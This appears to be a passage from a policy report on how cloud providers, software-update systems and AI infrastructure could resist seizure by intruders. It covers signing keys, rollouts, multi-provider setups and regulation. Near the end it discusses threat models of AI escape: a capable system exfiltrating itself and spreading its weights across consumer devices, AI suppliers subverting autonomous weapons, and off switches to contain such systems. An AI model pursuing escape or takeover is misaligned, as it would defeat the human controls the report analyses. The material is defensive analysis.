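Malicious code can defeat the rollout schedule by doing nothing for four days. All 600,000 pumps would then have it before the first one misbehaved, and the uneventful rollout would have made everyone more confident in it. The flaw in Microsoft's July update escaped notice this way by accident, staying dormant for months. Malicious code could also check whether it was running on one of the machines that get updates first. Cloudflare sends some changes to its free customers before anyone else, for example, so the code might stay inactive for them.

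Staged rollout still helps against malicious code that acts as soon as it is installed, provided the intruder can't change the schedule. If the manufacturer's release server sets the percentage of devices that receive an update at each stage, someone who controls that server can send the update to all of them on the first day.

Cloudflare has extended its use of staged releases since its outages. Its *Code Orange* describes Snapstone, a new system that releases settings and data files gradually and reverses them if the network's health declines. The company expects that a file like the one behind the November 2025 outage would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Its engineers already understand that fault, so the prediction is weaker evidence of how well Snapstone would contain an unfamiliar one.

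After the February 2026 outage, Tuber and Trumic also promised a circuit breaker, which would stop changes that happen too fast or too broadly. It would also help against some attackers. If Stryker's device console had allowed only 50 erasures an hour, the attackers could have erased only 150 devices in three hours instead of about 80,000. But they had an administrator's powers and might have raised the limit, so it would have had to be one that no single administrator could change.

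### Running without the control plane

A system has static stability if it keeps working as before when something it depends on fails. On Amazon's cloud, each physical machine stores the information it needs to route traffic for its virtual servers. If the control plane goes down, customers may be unable to start new servers, but existing ones should keep running, as they did in the October 2025 outage.

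Static stability requires spare capacity. A service spread over three zones needs 50% more capacity than its normal load uses, so that any two zones can handle the full load. It also needs constant attention because any new feature or dependency can accidentally break it, as van der Merwe points out.

Static stability lets owners disconnect a seized control plane without stopping everything that runs under it. If hospitals' servers could run for a week on their own, a government would have a much easier choice about whether to cut off a seized cloud provider. Static stability doesn't block bad commands, so an intruder can still use a working control plane to delete servers.

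AWS's *Static stability* advises customers to choose recovery methods that need as few changes as possible and don't rely on control planes, because a control plane may be down during an emergency. The case for this advice is even stronger if the control plane might be compromised, since every new server it created would then be suspect.

Cloudflare now applies a similar idea to data files. If a new file is unreadable, its software keeps using the old one, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, the software can "fail open" by skipping the check or "fail closed" by blocking the traffic. For the bot filter, Cloudflare chose to fail open so real visitors can still reach customers' websites.

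That is sensible for reliability, but someone who could break the filter would then get past it. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* that this trade-off is unavoidable, because any system that keeps bad people out can also keep good people out by mistake.

### Three keys out of five

Suppose the manufacturer uses threshold signing for its updates, giving five people one key each and requiring any three of them to sign. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting at least three is

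$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{5-k}\approx 0.0012,$$

or 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

Requiring all five signatures would make forgery even harder, but losing one key would stop every update. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of being unavailable, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five is missing. With a three-of-five rule, updates stop only when at least three are missing, which again has a 0.12% chance. The rule protects about equally well against theft and loss.

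Sigstore, a free service for signing software, uses this rule for its most important keys. It chose its first five keyholders from different companies and regions, and they created their keys on hardware devices during a live stream, according to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021). Sigstore's instructions set the default threshold at three.

The calculation fails if the keys aren't really separate. If all five are on one server that an attacker has a 5% chance of entering, the chance of forgery returns to 5%. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) warns that small organizations with many keys are likely to store them together, which makes them no more secure than a single key. It also recommends varying the types of key and the software that generates them. Even a 1% chance of a flaw common to all five keys would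 raise the chance of forgery to 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure for independent keys.

An attacker may not need to steal any keys. In 2008, an intruder at Red Hat, which makes a popular version of Linux, got several malicious versions of a program signed with the company's key. The key was kept in special hardware, as DigiNotar's keys were in 2011, and Red Hat believed it remained safe. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat being able to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. Even five honest keyholders offer little protection if they all sign whatever the build server sends them.

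### Approval by a second person

Most software changes need a colleague's approval rather than a signing ceremony. AWS (2021) told NIST that its release system blocks any code a second engineer hasn't reviewed. After that review, no person looks at the change before it goes live. Automated tests follow, but they check whether the software works and can't be relied on to detect a hidden purpose.

Requiring two people to approve a release catches many mistakes and stops a lone insider from releasing whatever they like. It is weaker against an intruder who can act as both people, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October with two engineers' tokens, so the approvals need to come from separate devices and logins, ideally through different identity providers.

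Emergencies create pressure to loosen rules like this. Before its recent program, Cloudflare limited emergency access to a handful of people, and a network-wide outage could lock everyone else out of the tools for fixing it. The company has since created backup login routes for 18 key services and made emergency access more widely available. It tested them in an April 2026 drill with more than 200 staff.

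Each extra person with emergency access is another target. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising any one person's access, the chance of getting in is about 0.5% with five people and 18% with 200. Cloudflare doesn't say how many people now have access. AWS recommends that emergency routes have time limits, extra monitoring, and controls at least as strict as the normal ones.

### Credentials that expire and keys that customers hold

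A credential that expires within an hour is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day. Such a short lifetime would have helped with LiteLLM's forgotten master key, which worked for months after the company published it by mistake.

Sigstore's *Security model* describes a way to sign software releases without storing a signing key. A programmer logs in through an identity provider and receives a short-lived certificate. The key exists only in the computer's memory during signing, so no one can steal it later. A public record shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so the release remains acceptable after the certificate expires. An intruder who takes over the programmer's login can still obtain a new certificate.

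Short credential lifetimes conflict with static stability. If the manufacturer's servers use one-hour credentials, they will all lose access within an hour of the manufacturer disconnecting a seized identity provider. One-day credentials would last another 12 hours on average, but a thief could use stolen ones for just as long. One answer is to keep a second, offline source of credentials for the few systems that must not stop.

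Customers can also hold encryption keys that the provider doesn't have. If a hospital encrypts its records before uploading them, an intruder who seizes the cloud provider can copy only scrambled data, but can still delete it. This approach works poorly when the provider has to process the data, because its computers then need the key or the unscrambled records. If the hospital loses its key, nobody can restore the records.

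Requiring a customer's signature can also block commands. The pumps could refuse any update that lacks signatures from both the manufacturer and the hospital, so someone who seized the manufacturer's update channel would also need to deceive or break into each hospital. But a hospital that automatically signs everything it receives adds no protection, and many hospitals lack staff who can inspect a pump's software.

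### Dividing the power to sign updates

Samuel and colleagues found that the update systems of products including Firefox, Ubuntu and Google's programs each relied on a single key to show that an update was genuine. They designed The Update Framework (TUF), which divides that power among four roles with separate keys.

- Root states which keys count for each role. Its own keys should stay offline.
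- Targets lists the genuine update files, with a digital fingerprint of each.
- Snapshot, which the 2010 design called "release", lists the current version of every such list, so that nobody can combine old and new ones.
- Timestamp regularly confirms which snapshot is the latest, in a statement that soon expires.

The timestamp guards against a freeze attack, which is harder to notice than a hostile update. The attacker keeps telling the hospital's pump server that there is nothing new, so the pumps never receive the fix for a known flaw. Under TUF, the last genuine timestamp expires after perhaps a day or two, and the server can then warn its owners.

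The table shows what a thief could do with each set of keys, assuming the thief can also intercept the machines' requests for updates.

| Stolen keys | Hostile updates | Freeze attack | Old and new files combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
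| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In practice, protection depends mostly on the targets keys. The timestamp has to change constantly, so a server signs it automatically, and many projects automate signing the snapshot too. An intruder on that server may get both sets of keys. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles and accept a single key each for the timestamp and snapshot roles.

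Under The Update Framework (TUF), the root keyholders can safely replace stolen keys if the thief has fewer than the threshold. Fedora, another version of Linux, had no such method in 2008. After an intruder reached its signing server, Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. TUF has the same problem if thieves get enough root keys to meet the threshold. In that case, its specification advises owners to assume that the attackers have taken over the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

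Separating two roles loses most of its benefit when both use the same keys. Under Sigstore's instructions, the same five keyholders sign for both the root and targets roles, so a thief with three of their keys could sign for both.

TUF can also limit the reach of each publisher. In a trial with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 packages its own role, so that someone who stole a programmer's key could sign only that programmer's packages. The compressed list of versions was 460 kilobytes, about the same as the 446 kilobytes PyPI's installer already downloaded on each run. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, divides roles in the same way.

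But TUF relies on the publisher's internal processes being secure. Even with TUF, SolarWinds' customers would still have received the malicious version of Orion, because the company would have listed it as genuine.

### Public logs and reproducible builds

A public log of signed releases makes secret signing much harder. Sigstore's log is append-only, so others can detect it if anyone changes or removes an entry. If the manufacturer has released 12 updates this year but the log contains 13 signatures, anyone who compares the two numbers can see that somebody has used the manufacturer's key or login without permission.

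The log doesn't prevent the forgery, and it reveals it only if somebody checks. Sigstore warns that misuse may go undetected if no third party monitors its logs, and it leaves users responsible for spotting certificates issued in their names. A log would also have recorded the compromised version of Orion as an ordinary release, because SolarWinds meant to publish it and didn't know it had been tampered with.

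Reproducible builds can catch attacks that tamper with the build process. If the same source code always produces an identical package, several people can build it separately and compare hashes. SolarWinds' intruders tampered with the build, so a clean second server would have produced a different package. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each of two build servers, the chance of compromising both is 0.25%.

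Making builds identical takes work, because a package may contain the time it was created or use whatever version of a component is newest that day. Amazon cuts off its build servers' network access, partly to make builds more reproducible. Outsiders can't rebuild a program whose source code is secret, so a company like the pump manufacturer would have to run both servers itself, with different administrators. If the back door is in the source code, as it was at XZ, every server will include it in the build.

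### Offline recovery and work by hand

An offline copy is one of the few things an intruder in the control plane can't alter, because it can't receive commands. But it has to be older than the break-in. If the manufacturer keeps its last 12 weekly backups and hostile code goes unnoticed for nine months, as it did in SolarWinds' updates, all 12 may contain the code. Also keeping one copy from each year would help, though the company could lose up to a year's changes by restoring one.

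The tools for restoring a copy have to be independent too. Amazon's engineers try to avoid making a control plane depend on the thing it controls. Yet the team behind DSQL, one of Amazon's newer databases, keeps its control plane's records in DSQL. Van der Merwe reports that this makes the failure of a zone much less painful. That gain in reliability isn't evidence that Amazon could rebuild the service if an intruder seized it.

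People can also do some of the work by hand. When Amazon had to fix a security flaw in its early years, van der Merwe's office divided up the servers, and everyone worked through a share in shifts. He says this works for a few hundred machines but not for millions. At ten minutes each, 300 machines take 50 hours of work, while a million would take more than 4,000 people a 40-hour week.

Manual work is more practical where the staff are as spread out as the machines. Setting 2,000 pumps by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 20 hospital employees about 17 hours. Three hundred such hospitals could do this at once in the same 17 hours, because each has its own staff. The staff would need a trustworthy list of doses, on paper or on a disconnected computer, and enough practice to use it.

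### When safety systems cause outages

Many of these designs add software, and that software can fail. *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (Hochstein, 2017) proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a smaller problem by hand or a subsystem meant to improve reliability. Hochstein gave three examples from Amazon. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of storage servers gradually used up their memory. In 2015, healthy database servers took themselves out of service, presumably under a rule meant to handle faults. In 2017, an employee investigating a slow billing system ran a command that removed too many servers.

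More recent outages fit the pattern. Hochstein points out in *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* that the software that failed at Cloudflare in November 2025 exists to protect websites. The faulty cleanup job of February 2026 was part of a safety program and replaced a manual process that Cloudflare considered risky.

Safety systems can be involved in a large share of outages and still do more good than harm. Suppose a service would have 100 outages a year without them, and that they prevent 95 but cause 5 new ones. The service then has 10 outages, 90% fewer than without them, and half of those involve a safety system. Hochstein chose his examples from published reports and calls his idea a conjecture, so the true share of outages that involve safety systems is unknown.

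An intruder could exploit safety systems. If servers withdraw themselves when a health check fails, someone who can falsify the check can make healthy servers withdraw. Many machines also accept commands to revoke keys, so whoever seizes the power to issue those commands can lock out the rightful owners.

### Protection against accidents and against adversaries

Automatic rollback and failing open protect only against accidents. The same is true of staged rollouts that rely on a server the intruder controls to keep to the schedule, and of cells or regions that share an administrator's login. Most of the other practices can protect against both accidents and intruders, under the conditions in the table.

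| Practice | Against accidents | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rollback | Reverses changes that trip an alarm | Little use against code that trips none |
| Failing open | Keeps traffic moving | Can let an intruder through |
| Staged rollout | Catches faults that appear quickly | Helps only against code that acts at once, on a schedule the intruder can't change |
| Cells and regions | Keep a fault in one part | Help if each part has its own credentials and administrators |
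| Static stability | Keeps services running in an outage | Lets owners disconnect a seized control plane |
| Several approvals or keys | Catch mistakes and survive lost keys | Help if the logins, devices and keys are separate |
| Short-lived credentials | Limit the harm from leaked keys, but can cause outages | Give a thief less time |
| Customer-held keys | Add the risk of losing the key | Limit spying, or block updates the customer hasn't approved |
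| TUF's divided roles | Allow safe replacement of lost keys | Limit what most stolen keys can do |
| Public logs | Help trace errors | Expose secret signing if somebody monitors them |
| Reproducible builds | Reveal errors in the build | Reveal tampering in the build, but not in the source |
| Offline recovery | Restores lost data | Works if the copy is older than the break-in |
| Manual fallback | Keeps essential work going | Works while staff have the numbers and skills |

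The evidence for the middle column is much better than for the last column. Providers have had many outages and published accounts of them. But their design documents mostly describe failures rather than intruders, and few published attacks have tested these practices directly.

Some of the weaker practices would become much stronger if something outside the provider enforced them. For example, each hospital's pump server could refuse any update until three days after it appeared in a public log. An intruder at the manufacturer could not then skip the stages, and outside researchers would have three days to inspect the update. Malicious code that stayed dormant for four days would still get through unless a researcher found it. Urgent security fixes would also arrive three days late unless the hospital had a safe way to make exceptions.

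## Spreading dependence across providers, and what it costs

A provider can divide its service into cells and its keys among several people, but everything still belongs to one company under one government. Customers can depend less on any one company by using several, or by running AI models themselves. This protects against some attackers but makes attacks easier for others.

### Antitrust and the cost of leaving

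After the outages of November 2026, *Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026) called for stronger antitrust enforcement and for interoperability rules, which make competing services work together. Mir wrote it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group. EFF (2024) had made a fuller argument after the CrowdStrike crash, describing how vendors sell a cheap bundle of services, wait until the customer depends on it, then obstruct alternatives and raise the price. A company that wants to change email providers may have to move its data and settings by hand or hire expensive consultants.

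Regulators first focused on the fees cloud providers charge customers for moving data to a competitor. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that waiving those fees has achieved little and that lawmakers should address bundling.

These writers mostly have prices and outages in mind, but easier switching would also help customers leave a seized provider. They might not be able to leave quickly. A hospital group with a petabyte of records (a million gigabytes) and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would need more than nine days to copy them, and the intruder could cut the connection on the first day. Customers who already keep a second copy elsewhere are much better off.

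### Two ways to use three providers

Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once to keep payments moving, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Suppose the hospital pharmacy did the same with its drug orders, and an attacker had an independent 2% chance of seizing each provider. The attacker's chance of controlling the orders would depend on whether one provider could place an order alone.

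| Arrangement | Attacker can read the records | Attacker can place a false order | Attacker can block all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Three providers, any of which can place an order | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Three providers, two of which must agree | 5.9% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The second arrangement is the natural choice for surviving outages, but it makes a false order about three times as likely as with a single provider. Requiring two providers to agree reduces that risk, but a program has to compare their answers, and whoever seizes that program can ignore both. Both arrangements also give an attacker more places to read the records.

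Forethought proposes dividing a military's autonomous weapons among several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough weapons to stage a coup. This would fail if every supplier used models from the same AI project, since that project could subvert all the weapons. Forethought therefore recommends that different projects supply the AI that designs and pilots them. Projects of similar ability could also monitor one another's systems, which would be impossible if one had a large lead.

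Buying from several suppliers is sensible, but it is in tension with the report's own observation that a few battalions have been enough for past coups. If an army buys equally from four suppliers, someone who subverts one still captures a quarter of its autonomous weapons. Splitting the purchases protects the country only if the other three-quarters can recognize what is happening and intervene.

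Small suppliers may also be easier to break into. Suppose a team that watches for intruders around the clock costs $20 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a cloud provider with $100 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $100 million. According to EFF, Microsoft has made a similar case to US regulators by promoting the security benefits of centralized cloud services. The theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023 shows that large providers can be breached too, but a small provider could hardly have afforded to investigate 46 hypotheses about the theft.

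### Orders from a government

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that the world's networks for money and information tend to form hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can collect information that passes through the hub, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off from the hub, which it calls the chokepoint effect. Its examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with EU sanctions.

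Neither effect requires hacking, but the first is a form of espionage and the second a form of denial, like the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026. To seize a hub by law, a state would instead have to make its owner issue a new command. The United States tried something close to this in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A company can resist an order it thinks is wrong, at least where courts are independent and the order isn't secret.

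A sovereign cloud is meant to put the hub under the law of the customer's country, ideally with local owners and staff. Information Age's *Microsoft outage shows big tech can't be 'too big to fail'* (2026) urges Australia to pursue such "digital sovereignty". Storing data inside the country is only part of this. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever the providers store it, and a foreign parent company may still supply the software and updates. A good test would be whether the cloud could run for a month with every link to the parent company cut.

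Partial separation still helps against intruders. The flaw that Mollema found in Microsoft's identity service probably did not affect the company's national clouds, because they have their own signing keys.

But a sovereign cloud also gives the country's own government more power over the hub, so it suits people who fear foreign governments more than their own. A prime minister planning a coup, for example, would find it easier to command a domestic provider than a foreign one.

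### Models that no vendor can change

Open-weight models reduce dependence further, because no vendor can rewrite or withdraw a copy that runs on the customer's own computers. The customer still depends on the website that supplies the weights when downloading them. Forethought suggests recording a model's digital fingerprint immediately after training and saving it in several safe places. Comparing a downloaded copy with that fingerprint would expose a later swap, but not a backdoor planted during training.

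The disadvantage of releasing an open-weight model is that nobody can recall it. Anthropic suspended two models in one evening in June, but a developer that found its open-weight model was dangerous could only ask people to delete their copies. Closed models also become harder to protect as more organizations hold copies. If each holder has an independent 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 2% with one holder and 18% with ten. Forethought, which generally opposes a single national AI project, accepts that such a project could have better security and face less pressure to race.

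### Concentration as an off switch

If a dangerous AI system needs large data centers and a few companies run most of them, people know where to switch it off. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data center. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electric power, which would probably harm billions of people by cutting off medical care, food and water.

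Concentration matters most for Class 1, which works only if the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period after a capable system escapes but before it has built backups elsewhere. After that, the system might have split its weights among thousands of consumer devices. A swarm of weaker agents could be just as hard to eradicate, because it would already be spread over clouds and people's own machines.

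Defenders have to close every refuge, while the system needs only one. Suppose the authorities have an independent 99% chance of shutting down each provider in time. With three providers, the chance of shutting them all down is 97%. With a hundred, it is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37.$$

This is the strongest argument against dispersal, but it fails if the hostile system has already seized the providers' control planes. Concentration helps most against a system that escapes from a lab and needs to rent or steal computing power, and least against a trusted operator inside a cloud provider.

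The off switch can be separate from the chokepoint. People can cut the power to a building without using its control plane, so a physical off switch only requires that the sites be known and few enough to manage. How much an attacker could seize by command depends on how many sites share the same controls. A country could have 30 large data centers, each with its own administrators and keys, and a register of where to cut the power. That would keep much of the benefit of concentration while preventing an attacker from taking control of all 30 through one break-in. But the authorities would need people at each site, and the owners would lose some of the efficiency of running the sites together.

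Gruetzemacher proposes switches of this kind for energy infrastructure, with physical controls that hackers can't bypass and a restart that needs two people. The paper also suggests robot hardware that stops working without regular cryptographic permission from human-controlled infrastructure. This is riskier because the permission service would be a new chokepoint. Whoever seized it could stop everyone else's robots while renewing permission for hostile ones, though they wouldn't necessarily be able to steer any.

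The paper also recommends that circuit breakers disconnect systems by default if someone compromises the breaker itself. This protects better against a takeover, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. A hundred taxis that stop when they lose contact with a server can block a city's roads, as happened in Wuhan.

### What regulators can demand

Competition cases could make it easier to leave the big cloud providers. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose conduct rules on them. In November 2025, the European Commission began examining whether their clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which can require interoperability. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act also bans charges for switching cloud providers. None of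 these measures is mainly about security. As ProMarket points out, antitrust law exists to punish abuse of market power and doesn't require critical services to be resilient.

Finance has more direct rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets regulators oversee technology companies that are critical to banks and insurers. Regulators named 19 such companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the regulators based their choice partly on how easily customers could replace each company.

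The overseers can inspect a provider and recommend changes. The European Union's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022) gives the provider 60 days to say it will follow the recommendations or explain why not, which is far too slow for an attack in progress. The 2022 law also allows daily penalties of up to 1% of a provider's average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover. These penalties enforce demands for information, inspections and reports, but not the recommendations.

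Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that the list omits some providers that arguably qualify, and that there was a global outage on the day it came out. On that day, November 18, an oversized bot file crashed the network of Cloudflare, which isn't among the 19 providers listed.

The UK's regime for "critical third parties" took longer to begin. The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from July 13, 2026, and Wraight reports that it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17. A parliamentary committee had asked in January for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the list by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The nine include Google and Microsoft, which supply AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

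Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* explains that designated companies must manage cyber and supply-chain risks, report certain incidents, and plan how customers can leave and recover their data. These duties should make a seizure less likely and easier to escape. But the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* describes the UK regime's focus as risks from service disruption, and hackers can gain access without disrupting service, as those who read US officials' email in 2023 did. Neither the EU nor the UK regime limits how many banks can depend on one provider.

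UK regulators can also direct a designated company in writing to do or not do something, according to the Bank of England. During a seizure, they might tell a cloud provider to freeze all changes to the systems that banks use. But according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), their oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, so hospitals and power companies on the same cloud would have no such protection. A provider that had lost its control plane to an intruder might also be unable to carry out the order.
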